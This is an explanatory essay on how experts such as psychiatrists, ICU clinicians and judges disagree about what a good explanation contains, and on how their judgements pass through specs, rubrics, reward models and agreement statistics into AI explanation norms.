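# Expert disagreement about good explanations and the norms for how AI explains

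## What is an explanation norm for AI, and how does expert judgement enter it?

An explanation norm is a written rule or guideline about what an AI system's explanations should contain and what form they should take. Examples include "say how sure you are" and "define technical terms at first use." Developers collect these norms in a specification, or spec, a document that states how a model should behave (OpenAI's Model Spec is a public example). Because a general-purpose model may have to explain anything from tax law to chest pain, developers often ask lawyers, doctors and other professionals to help write the norms and rate the resulting answers. Those professionals frequently disagree about what a good explanation contains. How much their disagreement matters depends on what kind of explanation they have in mind, how their opinions reach the model, and what the published figures for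 agreement measure.

### Three things called an explanation

Suppose a bank uses a model to screen loan applications and turns an applicant down. She may want one of three kinds of explanation. The first describes how the model produced the refusal, including which facts about her it used and how it used them. This is what researchers in explainable AI (XAI), the field that develops methods for explaining the outputs of AI systems, usually mean by "explanation". The second helps her understand a subject, in this case why debts like hers make default more likely. A chatbot gives this kind of explanation when it describes an illness. The third gives the bank's reasons for the decision, which are the considerations that are supposed to justify it and that she could contest. Legal briefs and intelligence reports consist largely of reasons in this sense.

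In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) distinguish the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy", and note that even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble keeping the two apart. A model can rely on a proxy, such as a postcode, that predicts default without causing it. An accurate explanation of the model's decision would then cite the postcode, but an explanation of what makes someone credit-worthy would not, and the bank could hardly offer the postcode as a justification. So doctors' ratings of medical answers are evidence about how to explain a subject, and applying them to explanations of a model requires further argument.

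### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of a model can convince everyone and still be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. In a credit example from Martens and colleagues, the explanation cites "employment stability". Most applicants would probably accept that explanation, but the model does not use employment stability. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to show how the model reasoned. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge acts on grounds that played no part in the prediction.

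Jacovi and Goldberg advise that human ratings should play no role in testing faithfulness, and this applies directly to expert panels. Raters who could see how the model reached its output would not need the explanation, so they are rating only how convincing it is. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though the highlights do not reflect how the model decided.

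Tests of faithfulness therefore have to involve the model itself. One method deletes the words that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the model's output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that any explanation method would ever pass such tests in every case, and wanted researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

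When a chatbot explains an illness, medical accuracy matters more than whether the explanation reflects the chatbot's inner workings, so a doctor's rating is very useful. Expert ratings are harder to rely on when an AI gives reasons for a decision. A lawyer can tell whether the reasons support the conclusion, but not whether the AI reached it because of them.

### From an expert's remark to a model's behaviour

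The norm "say what would change this conclusion" has some support from psychology. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) drew on a survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He concluded that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, and that they expect one or two well-chosen causes, rarely the complete set. A statement of what would change a conclusion fits both habits. When the statement is about a model, it can also be tested, because anyone with access can change the fact in question, run the model again and see whether the conclusion changes.

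US intelligence analysts already work under a version of this norm. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires that reports, "as appropriate", "identify indicators that, if detected, would alter judgments". It also makes its standards the criteria for reviewing finished reports. *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019) reports that the office turned these standards into a 26-page rating scale with levels from poor to excellent, which two raters apply before a third checks their work.

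An AI developer's route is longer, and describing its middle stages requires three terms. A rubric is a list of criteria, often with points, for grading an answer. A reward model learns from human judgements to score answers, and developers use its scores to train another model. An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's answers, usually using a rubric. The table follows the norm through an invented case in which a patient asks whether a two-week cough needs antibiotics.

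| Stage | Form the norm takes | Where an expert's preference can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Remark | "I'd want to know what would make you think again." | Whom the developer asked, and the habits of that profession |
| Spec | "Where a conclusion is uncertain, state what would change it." | When the norm applies, and what gives way to it |
| Rubric | "Names a symptom that should send the patient to a doctor: 5 points." | Which symptoms count, and how many points they earn |
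| Example answers | A short reply that ends with breathlessness and returning fever | Length, tone and order, which come along with the content |
| Ratings | Scores for a few hundred answers | How strictly each rater reads the criterion |
| Reward model or LLM judge | A score for any new answer | Whose ratings it learned from, or whose wording is in its prompt |
| Trained model | Warning signs appear in most medical answers | Who decides that the result is good enough to release |

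The number of points looks like a clerical detail and is not. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where *s* is the answer's score on criterion *c*ₖ and *w*ₖ is the weight of that criterion. Training then makes high-reward answers more likely, commonly with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Say accuracy carries 10 points, plain language 3, and naming what would change the conclusion 5. An accurate, plain answer without warning signs gets 13. An accurate but technical answer with them gets 15, and training favours it. Cut the 5 to 2 and the technical answer drops to 12, so training now favours the plain one. Nobody has changed their mind about coughs.

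Van Gelder noticed that adding up points, as the intelligence scale does, also makes every criterion optional. A report with glaring errors of logic can still get a high total from the other criteria unless the rubric sets a minimum score for logic.

There is direct evidence of how raters use such a rubric. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had 15 raters, all of whom had or were working towards research degrees, score 64 human-written reports on invented intelligence problems using a lightly adapted version of the ODNI scale. The raters first spent two hours discussing sample reports until they agreed on how to read the criteria. Afterwards they complained of box-ticking. A report could earn marks for headings that separated facts from assumptions, even if it drew the distinction badly. One rater said that a report giving a probability without explaining it would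 get "fair", while one that tried to explain and got it wrong would lose marks. Raters also supplied their own weights where the scale gave none. A reward model trained on scores like these would presumably reward including a warning more than making it useful, and the model trained with it would add warnings to everything.

Experts' preferences still affect the scores when an LLM judge replaces the raters. Shan and Shao note that a rubric's wording and format can shift a judge's scores, so whoever phrased the criterion still has influence. Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners for *ExCritique*, and those from industry described automated judges as almost always the default for evaluating open-ended text.

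Rubrics do change behaviour in this way. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used checklist rubrics as the training signal, with off-the-shelf language models as judges. The resulting models clearly outperformed models rewarded with a judge's score on a simple rating scale. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a smaller and more transparent case, though it concerns following complicated instructions rather than giving explanations. The researchers took 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-curated yes-or-no criteria, and trained a small open model on an LLM judge's scores. On 81 prompts kept out of training, the mean rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The final score is somewhat inflated because they used the same 81 prompts to choose the best of ten saved versions of the model.

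### How to read a figure for agreement

Studies of whether experts share a standard commonly use four statistics. The simplest is percentage agreement, the share of items on which raters gave the same verdict. Suppose two raters each judge 100 explanations.

| | Rater B: good | Rater B: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: good | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Rater A: bad | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

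They agree on 84%. But two people who each say "good" 88% of the time would agree often even if they never read the explanations. Both would say "good" in 0.88 × 0.88 = 77.4% of cases and both "bad" in 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.4%, which makes 78.9% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got beyond that, as a share of how far they could have got:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.789}{1 - 0.789} \approx 0.24$$

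Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.24 looks poor. If the two raters instead judged a different set of explanations, agreed that 42 were good and 42 were bad, and still disagreed on 16, agreement would remain 84%, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.68.

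Both numbers are correct. In the original table, the two raters agreed on only 4 of the 20 explanations that at least one of them called bad. A reader can rely on these raters to tell whether most of the explanations are acceptable, but not to identify the bad ones.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can count a 1 against a 5 as a bigger disagreement than a 4 against a 5. For the table above, alpha is about 0.25. By Krippendorff's convention, data with an alpha below 0.67 are too unreliable to support conclusions.

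The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items, rather than from differences between raters or random noise. Researchers report it for a single rater or for the average of several, and the two can differ widely. In the study by Marcoci and colleagues, the single-rater ICC was 0.366, which they class as poor, but it was 0.608 for the average of three raters and 0.897 for the average of all 15. The increase came from averaging, which cancels individual quirks, and not from greater agreement between raters. A high average ICC therefore means that another panel of the same size would produce similar averages, though the members of each panel may still disagree a lot.

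Because the ICC is a share of the total variance, it falls when the items resemble one another. If the raters' noise has a variance of 1 and the quality of the explanations has a variance of 3, the single-rater ICC is 3/4, or 0.75. If the variance in quality is only 0.25 and the raters are no noisier, the ICC drops to 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. Marcoci and colleagues checked for this and found that other users' ratings of 40 of the reports ran from 10 to 85 out of 100, so uniform quality probably does not explain their low figure. This is a bigger concern with AI answers, because a good model may answer routine questions about equally well every time.

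Kappa and alpha have the same problem, sometimes severely. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which evaluated structured summaries of legal reasoning in court judgments, the ratings of the summaries' form matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. Yet kappa was −0.11, because nearly all the ratings fell in one category, which made chance agreement about as high as actual agreement. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports plain percentages alongside kappa and alpha.

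A negative alpha means that raters differ over the same item more than randomly paired ratings from the whole set would, which can be a sign of real opposition. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing for mental-health AI, reports an alpha of −0.203 (confidence interval −0.244 to −0.160) for three raters' scores of how well the AI kept boundaries. It describes this as systematic divergence, meaning that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. The interval rules out sampling chance but does not by itself rule out a difference in severity. If one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, their alpha is close to −1 even though they never rank two answers in opposite orders.

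Alpha can also fall below zero when the material is nearly uniform. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored models' behaviour over simulated days of conversation. Alpha was nominally negative for four models that stayed at the lowest stage of recognising the problem throughout, even though the raters agreed most about these models.

*Counting on Consensus* (2026) warns that scores from different agreement measures are not always comparable, so an ICC of 0.4 in one study and a kappa of 0.4 in another do not show that two professions disagree equally.

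### One text for many readers

Even if experts agreed perfectly on a norm, it might not suit the people who read the explanations. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, showed laypeople written scenarios, such as a refused loan, with explanations in six styles. One style listed all the causes, another described what the applicant would have had to change, and others compared her with different applicants or with her own past. Contrastive explanations, the kind that Miller's review favours, were not the most preferred or the easiest to understand overall. Preferences varied with the reader and the situation. Miller himself had warned that the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge whether an explanation helps a lay user, and the same may be true of specialists who write for patients.

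Researchers have not settled how to measure whether an explanation is good. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 user studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* and reported that the field has no consensus on evaluation and defines the same quality in several ways. The practitioners who spoke to Hossain and colleagues saw no single definition of a good explanation, because what counts as good depends on the task.

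The people writing a spec still have to settle on one sentence about what would change a conclusion, and the model will apply it both for the patient who wants a single clear instruction and for the nurse who wants the thresholds. The specialist and the family doctor who advised on the spec may have wanted different sentences, and a reader of the finished spec cannot tell whose was chosen.

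## Do clinicians agree on what a good explanation contains?

Clinicians study the same guidelines and explain illness for a living, so they might be expected to share a standard for good explanations. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* is the most detailed test of whether they do. Three psychiatrists scored AI replies to people in distress, and the researchers interviewed them about how they had scored. Those interviews make the study useful here, although it bears only partly on explanation norms because the replies mix advice and comfort with explanation.

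### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

The researchers wrote 90 invented messages that someone might send to a chatbot. The messages covered conditions including depression, psychosis and ADHD, at three levels of severity and three levels of directness. In a direct message about drinking, the writer complains that "these hangovers are killing me", while in an indirect one the writer mentions an after-work routine that has become "a bit more... elaborate". Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered every message, producing 360 replies.

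Three certified psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors without knowing which model had written it. Beforehand, they had spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, scoring practice examples and discussing their differences. While they scored the replies, the screen showed a description of every level on every scale. The table gives each psychiatrist's mean score and the single-rater ICC.

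| Factor | A | B | C | Single-rater ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 |
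| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

By the convention the researchers use, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, and all eight are well below that. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the ICCs to between 0.223 and 0.556, still below the 0.60 that counts as good. The low ICCs for harm may partly reflect replies of similar quality, since most harm scores are near the top of the scale.

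The researchers measured disagreement in points by averaging how far each score lay from the mean of the three psychiatrists' scores. If two psychiatrists give a reply a 4 and the third gives it a 3, that average distance is 0.44. It was 0.46 for messages about ADHD and 0.60 for messages about suicidal thoughts. So a one-point difference was ordinary, and the differences were larger where a mistake would do the most harm. According to the abstract, disagreement was greatest for suicide and self-harm, although the detailed results show a slightly higher figure for hallucinations (0.602 against 0.598). Seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm.

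### The missing disclaimer

The psychiatrists disagreed most about how clearly a reply should state the AI's limits and send the user to a professional. On this factor, Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that Psychiatrist A gave a 4. In the interview, C described giving high grades only to replies that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and was surprised at how few did. A considered a reply's boundaries adequate if it "doesn't claim to be therapy and suggests professional help".

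This helps to explain the factor's negative alpha of −0.203. C set a standard that almost no reply met and so hardly ranked the replies at all, rather than ranking them in the opposite order from A. The disagreement is sharp but narrow, and a spec could settle it with a rule on whether every reply about mental health must disclose that it comes from an AI.

The rubric's wording probably widened the gap. Its description of a 2, "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", combines two faults that can occur separately. A reply that omits the disclaimer but stays within its role fits only half of that description, and it doesn't fit a 4, which requires a "clear role statement". C seems to have scored on the wording about disclaimers, and A on the wording about overstepping and referral. The researchers attribute the disagreement to a clash of principles rather than confusion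 about the rubric, and the interviews largely support this. Still, separate criteria for disclosure and overstepping would have shown whether A and C agreed about overstepping.

How much clinicians disagreed also depended on the model. On boundaries, the average distance from the mean was 0.92 for GPT-5's replies and 0.76 for Grok-4's, the next highest. So a developer who measures agreement on one model's answers cannot assume it will hold for another model.

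### Was the strictest psychiatrist really the strictest?

The researchers describe C as the most demanding of the three, based partly on what looks like a mistake. In their results section, they state that higher scores on the two harm factors mean more harm, and they conclude from C's means of 4.73 and 4.78 that C found the replies both more dangerous and less adequate than A and B did. But in the appendix's rubric, a 5 for severity means "No foreseeable harm", and a 1 covers death or irreversible harm. The methods section also gives 5 as the best score on every factor.

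The psychiatrists had the rubric in front of them, so C was almost certainly the one who judged the replies safest. Otherwise, C would have rated typical answers from four well-known chatbots as close to lethal, which would fit badly with C's interview remark that the harm was often "a missed opportunity" to direct someone to appropriate help.

Read this way, C was strict about disclaimers and empathy, as strict as B about correctness, and the least worried of the three about harm, while B saw the most harm. Across all factors, B scored higher than C in 37% of comparisons and lower in 31%, so the two were about equally strict overall, but about different things. If a developer corrected for "severity" by adding a constant to C's scores, the change would be appropriate for disclaimers but not for harm.

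### Three outlooks

The researchers identified three clinical outlooks from interviews that lasted 45 to 60 minutes each. A, a child and adolescent psychiatrist with four years' experience, had what they call a safety-first outlook. A asked whether each reply could hurt someone, and tended to pass it if it could not. B, who had treated adults for 13 years, cared most about whether a reply would lead a person to seek help, and counted a safe answer as a failure if it was "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". C, who had eight years' experience in child and adult psychiatry, stressed cultural context. C also favored explicit limits, because a chatbot cannot determine how isolated its users are or whom else they might consult.

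These are recognisable positions, and a spec writer could meet any of them on an advisory panel, but the evidence that they produced the scores is weaker. Only one psychiatrist represents each outlook, and the interviews came after the scoring, so each psychiatrist could have fitted an explanation to scores they had already given. A safety-first outlook might just as well have led to the harshest scores, and on the corrected reading of the harm scales, B saw the most danger, not A. Each psychiatrist also scored each reply only once, so nobody knows how closely they would have matched their own scores a month later. The researchers add that views about whether AI belongs in mental health care at all probably influenced the ratings.

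The scores also suggest that the experts did not judge all eight factors separately. Scores for the severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91. B's scores for empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.40 for A's, so B apparently based both on one overall impression. If a developer splits a norm into fine criteria, some experts will still grade the answer as a whole.

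### Which explanation of a prediction is better?

Comparing two explanations should be easier than scoring each out of five, because raters need not agree on what a 4 means. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) tried this with explanations in the strict sense in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*. Their AI models used the first 48 hours of intensive-care records to predict outcomes such as death, and a language model turned an analysis of each mortality prediction into fewer than 150 words of prose.

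They produced two versions for each patient. One started from a list of the individual measurements that had mattered most, such as a creatinine value at hour 18. The other started from named clinical patterns, such as "Progressive AKI" (worsening acute kidney injury), and the measurements behind them. Four hospital specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, compared 50 pairs on three questions and could declare a tie. Fleiss' kappa in the table is a form of kappa for more than two raters.

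| Question | Majority for patterns | Majority for measurements | Tie or no majority | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which better identifies clinical concepts? | 39 | 4 | 7 | 0.04 |
| Which is more useful for deciding what to do next? | 23 | 9 | 18 | 0.18 |
| Which better represents the analysis it came from? | 4 | 4 | 42 | −0.06 |

On the first question, the group had a clear favourite, and so did each specialist, by margins from 30–20 to 30–3. Yet one specialist's verdict on a given pair barely predicted another's. Yeo and colleagues attribute this largely to ties and borderline cases. On the third question, one specialist declared 45 ties and another none. They also note that when two specialists both picked a side on the first question, they agreed 68% of the time.

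Because all four leaned towards the pattern version, their general leanings alone would produce agreement of about 64%. The agreement found after removing ties therefore shows very little consensus about individual cases. The results support a general norm, "name the clinical pattern instead of listing readings", much more strongly than they support using one specialist to grade individual explanations against it.

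Even the general norm needs a qualification, because the advantage seems to have come mostly from a familiar clinical label. When Yeo and colleagues removed the pattern names and kept the measurements, an LLM judge split 24 to 23 between the two versions. The third question, which the study calls faithfulness, was also easier than the one Jacovi and Goldberg had in mind. The specialists checked the prose against an analysis on their screens and did not have to judge whether that analysis captured how the model worked.

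### Explanations that doctors would not repeat to a colleague

Doctors can agree on a diagnosis without finding an explanation of it useful. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) gave eight physicians from two German epilepsy departments the case reports of ten real patients who had briefly lost consciousness. Each patient had had an epileptic seizure, a faint or a psychogenic seizure, which resembles an epileptic seizure but has a psychological origin. In eight of the ten cases, all the physicians chose the correct diagnosis.

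The physicians then rated three explanations per case, which the researchers had built from templates. The first listed two features that supported the diagnosis. The second described how the features would have had to differ for each alternative diagnosis to be likely. The third listed features that ruled the alternatives out. The physicians found the list of supporting features the clearest and most plausible, but most of them would not have used any of the three to explain the case to a colleague.

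Before seeing these explanations, the physicians had written their own. Most often they called the case typical of its diagnosis. The next most common approach was ruling out other diagnoses, followed by listing symptoms, and many combined two of these. One physician wrote that the history and the seizure were typical, with "no indications for differential diagnoses". So the physicians marked down the ruling-out explanation even though ruling out was the second most common approach in their own.

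The most likely reason is poor execution. The template always gave two features for each alternative, whether or not a neurologist would have picked them, and the physicians complained that simple and ambiguous cases got the same form of argument. A developer who took the ratings at face value would drop "rule out the alternatives" from the spec, even though these experts do it themselves. The same caution applies to the norm "say what would change this conclusion". The explanation closest to that norm scored below the plain list here, much as contrastive explanations did not come first with the laypeople Ahn and colleagues tested.

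### How much detail, and how sure?

In follow-up interviews, some of the epilepsy physicians asked for additions such as graphics and statistics on similar patients. Others feared that more material would overload them or put them off the tool. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, found a similar split among seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care. They showed the clinicians a prototype that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead and lists the factors behind the warning. Seven of the 14 said they wanted simple, brief and optional explanations, and one nurse wondered whether anyone would want an explanation at all. Three wanted deeper analysis of the possible reasons, and one of them asked for an alert that would name sepsis instead of just reacting to a temperature.

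These numbers count only the clinicians who raised a theme, and others may have agreed without saying so. Some themes also describe how explanations should vary with the situation, rather than rival standards. Several participants thought that junior staff need more explanation than senior staff, and that an uncertain case of pneumonia needs more explanation than a decision about beds. The epilepsy physicians likewise suggested more detail for less experienced doctors. Two clinicians who ask for different lengths may therefore have different readers in mind.

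Both groups wanted to know how sure the system was. The epilepsy physicians said a main reason they didn't use the explanations was that they lacked any information about certainty or reliability. In Australia, six clinicians raised certainty or possible bias, and one doctor asked for "shades of confidence". But seven also wanted what Rahman and colleagues call deterministic explanations, which fit how the clinician already thinks, and three wanted to leave out ambiguous factors. One senior doctor said that information without context was enough "to make me less certain". Perhaps these clinicians want a probability for the prediction and unambiguous reasons for it. If so, a norm that only requires models to express uncertainty would not give them the reasons they want.

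### Matching the clinician's judgement or helping to check it

Twelve of the 14 Australian clinicians linked their trust to whether the tool agreed with their own view of the patient. One preferred an explanation because it "fits with my ground truth". Rahman and colleagues also showed them cases in which two explanation methods gave different factors, or a different order of factors, for the same correct warning. The clinicians mostly did not mind these differences. They intended to examine the patient anyway, and cared more about whether the warning was correct. But every warning in these scenarios was correct, so the study cannot show how they would treat a persuasive explanation of a false warning.

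This preference is a problem for anyone who trains a model on clinicians' ratings, because an explanation that cites the factors a doctor expects will score well whether or not the system used them. Four participants saw value in a plausible explanation that might challenge their view, but being challenged is less pleasant than being agreed with, and ratings may well reflect that.

In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed the developers of a system used at a children's clinic in Norway to estimate an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The developers first asked the clinicians what explanation they would need to trust the system. The clinicians could not say, even when shown mock-ups. So the developers showed them predictions without explanations, always after the clinicians had decided on treatment, and waited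 for questions.

The system and the clinicians agreed about the first infant, so nobody asked any questions. For the second, the system estimated the risk at 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried, and the specialist in charge asked whether she could see what the model had based its estimate on. Around the same time, the developers watched three clinicians disagree about a video. One of them replayed a ten-second stretch three times and pointed, and the other two then agreed, without anyone putting the sign into words.

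The developers then built a graph of the estimated risk in each five-second stretch of video. For the third infant, the total risk was 8%, most of it from the last 30 seconds. The clinicians replayed those seconds, noticed a clenched fist, and dismissed it as a coincidence because they saw no other signs. The hardest case was the eighth infant. The system estimated the risk at 76%, but the clinicians thought it was low. The specialist's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and assessed the infant's movements further, and the infant did poorly. The clinicians kept their conclusion but decided to follow the child more closely.

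The graph shows experts where to look and leaves them to work out the reasons. That suits people who can check the evidence but would be of little use to parents. The study is also small, with three clinicians and nine infants, and it measured trust and use. Without the children's later diagnoses, nobody can tell whether the second look at the eighth infant was worthwhile. For spec writers, the most useful lesson may be that norms collected by asking experts what they want can miss what they turn out to use. The developers had assumed that clinicians would want an account of the model's inner workings, and the clinicians, when asked, could not correct them.

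### Causes divide raters more than events

Hospital accident reports describe what happened and explain why, so they can be used to compare how much reviewers agree on each. Teo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)*, had two reviewers score 150 reports of falls and medication incidents at a Singapore hospital. Nursing supervisors had written half the reports in the ordinary way and half with an AI tool that turned their spoken accounts into drafts. The reviewers did not know which were which. They rated nine items in each report as absent (0), partial (1) or clear and sufficient (2), with a separate mark for items that did not apply.

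Overall, the two raters agreed fairly well. They gave identical ratings 70.9% of the time, and the single-rater ICC for total completeness was 0.689. This is perhaps to be expected, since they came from the same nursing safety team and had practised together on ten other reports.

The three explanatory items accounted for 76 of the reviewers' 108 large disagreements. The reviewers differed by more than one category on contributing factors in 25.3% of reports, on mitigating factors in 15.3% and on the suspected cause in 10%, but on the description of events in only 3.3%. On a scale from 0 to 2, a gap that wide means that one reviewer found the item missing and the other found it clear and sufficient, or possibly that one thought it did not apply.

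A likely reason is that it is easier to tell when a description is complete than when a list of causes is. A description of a fall needs the time, the place and how the patient was hurt. Readers may disagree about whether the report should also include wet floors, staffing and a new sedative, because they differ on which causes an explanation must cover. The disagreement also affected what the hospital could conclude about its tool. Both reviewers rated the explanations in the AI-assisted reports higher, but one put the gain at 0.49 points and the other at 0.17, which was too small to distinguish from chance. These scores measure whether the reports stated causes sufficiently, not whether the causes were true.

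### When reviewers appear to agree

The best case for consensus comes from a narrower task. *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations* (Lamb, 2026) tested an app that rewrites doctors' notes in plain language for adults, teenagers, children or carers. Fifteen reviewers each judged the same ten rewritten notes beside the synthetic originals. Their mean ratings out of 5 were 4.49 for medical accuracy and 4.53 for clarity, and in 87.3% of their safety judgements they found nothing unsafe or misleading. However, four of the 15 were medical writers, and Lamb recruited the panel through his own professional networks and an online platform without verifying credentials.

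For agreement on safety Lamb reports 0.72 on Gwet's AC1, another statistic that corrects for chance. He chose it because lopsided ratings depress kappa and the ICC. AC1 and kappa define chance differently. With 87.3% of verdicts "safe", they give

$$p_e^{\text{AC1}} = 2 \times 0.873 \times 0.127 \approx 0.22 \qquad p_e^{\kappa} = 0.873^2 + 0.127^2 \approx 0.78$$

An AC1 of 0.72 implies that two reviewers gave the same verdict on the same note about 78% of the time. That is far above the chance level used in AC1 but equal to the one used in kappa, so kappa for the same judgements would be about zero.

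Both results are correct. Lamb's reviewers agreed that the app's output was mostly safe, but 19 of their 150 judgements were warnings, and they barely agreed on which notes deserved them. A developer can rely on such a panel to judge whether the app is broadly acceptable, but not to find the one dangerous explanation among ten. Similarly, the four specialists shared a favourite method but disagreed about the cases.

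The high ratings are still informative. Lamb asked reviewers whether each rewritten note preserved the original's key facts, left out nothing important and read clearly. The reviewers did not have to decide which causes to mention or how far to qualify a conclusion, because those choices had already been made in the original.

### Which contents do clinicians dispute?

None of these studies found clinicians who objected to explanations being correct and clear, describing plainly what happened, or helping the reader decide what to do next. Ten of the 14 intensive-care clinicians mentioned information they could act on, and psychiatrist B ranked actionability and empathy highest. A spec can include norms like these without taking sides. Grading explanations against them is harder, as the psychiatrists' ICC of 0.20 for correctness shows.

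The disclaimer was the only disputed item that clinicians flatly disagreed about including. They differed over how much an explanation should say about causes and how detailed it should be, and the right level of detail depended partly on the reader. They wanted to hear about uncertainty, but some did not want it to obscure the reasons. Many trusted explanations that matched their own reasoning, while clinicians at the clinic in Norway got more use from a graph that let them test their judgement against the system's. A spec for "explanations that clinicians find helpful" would leave it to the model whether to match clinicians' reasoning or help them test it.

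## Do judges, lawyers and other experts agree?

Judges spend much of their working lives reading other people's reasons, and they are the intended readers of legal briefs, the written arguments lawyers submit to courts. Their ratings of briefs are therefore good evidence of what one expert audience wants, whereas doctors who rate explanations for patients have to guess how patients will take them. Judges' preferences apply only partly to AI explanations, because a brief argues for one side and judges rate how persuasive it is, which is closer to plausibility than to accuracy.

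### What persuades a judge?

Flammer (2010), in *Persuading Judges*, tested whether judges find plain English more persuasive than legalese, the traditional style of long sentences and openings such as "COMES NOW the Plaintiffs". He mailed 800 randomly chosen US judges two versions of the same dull bankruptcy filing and asked which was more likely to persuade. The sample had 200 judges each from federal trial, federal appeal, state trial and state appeal courts. One version was always in legalese, with sentences averaging 25.2 words. For half the judges, the other version was in plain English, with a numbered list and sentences averaging 17.8 words. For the rest, it was informal, with contractions, the phrase "What's more" and sentences averaging 16.3 words. Flammer varied the order of the two versions and told nobody that he was studying plain English.

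Of the 800 judges, 292 replied. Among the 149 who chose between plain English and legalese, 66% preferred plain English. Among the 139 who chose between the informal version and legalese, 58% preferred the informal version.

| Judges | Chose plain English over legalese | Chose informal over legalese |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66% | 58% |
| Federal trial | 52% | 53% |
| Federal appeal | 73% | 58% |
| State trial | 72% | 53% |
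| State appeal | 65% | 69% |
| Men | 67% | 51% |
| Women | 61% | 83% |
| Urban trial | 63% | 59% |
| Rural trial | 73% | 45% |

Flammer concludes that judges prefer plain English, and as a statement about the majority that is right. But a two-thirds majority leaves a lot of disagreement. If two of these judges, picked at random, had read the same pair, the chance that they chose the same version would have been

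$$0.66^2 + 0.34^2 \approx 0.55$$

which is barely better than a coin toss. For the informal version the chance is 51%, and even the existence of a majority is uncertain, since 139 judges choosing at random would produce a split that uneven more than one time in 20.

Most of the differences between groups are too small to support conclusions. The rural result for the informal version comes from 20 judges, who split 11 to 9. The gap between women and men is harder to attribute to chance, although only 29 women saw the informal version. Flammer connects this gap to research showing that women write less formally than men. But women liked the plain version slightly less than men did, so they do not always prefer writing that is further from legalese.

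The versions also differ in more than style. The plain one is three-quarters of a page shorter, leaves out a paragraph and adds a step missing from the legalese version's argument. In the legalese version, the reader learns that a judge had praised the parties' filings and then, abruptly, that the opponent has not shown he is likely to win his appeal. In the plain version, the reader also learns that the opponent was treating the praise as a sign that he would win. Some judges may have chosen the plain version for its clearer argument rather than its shorter words.

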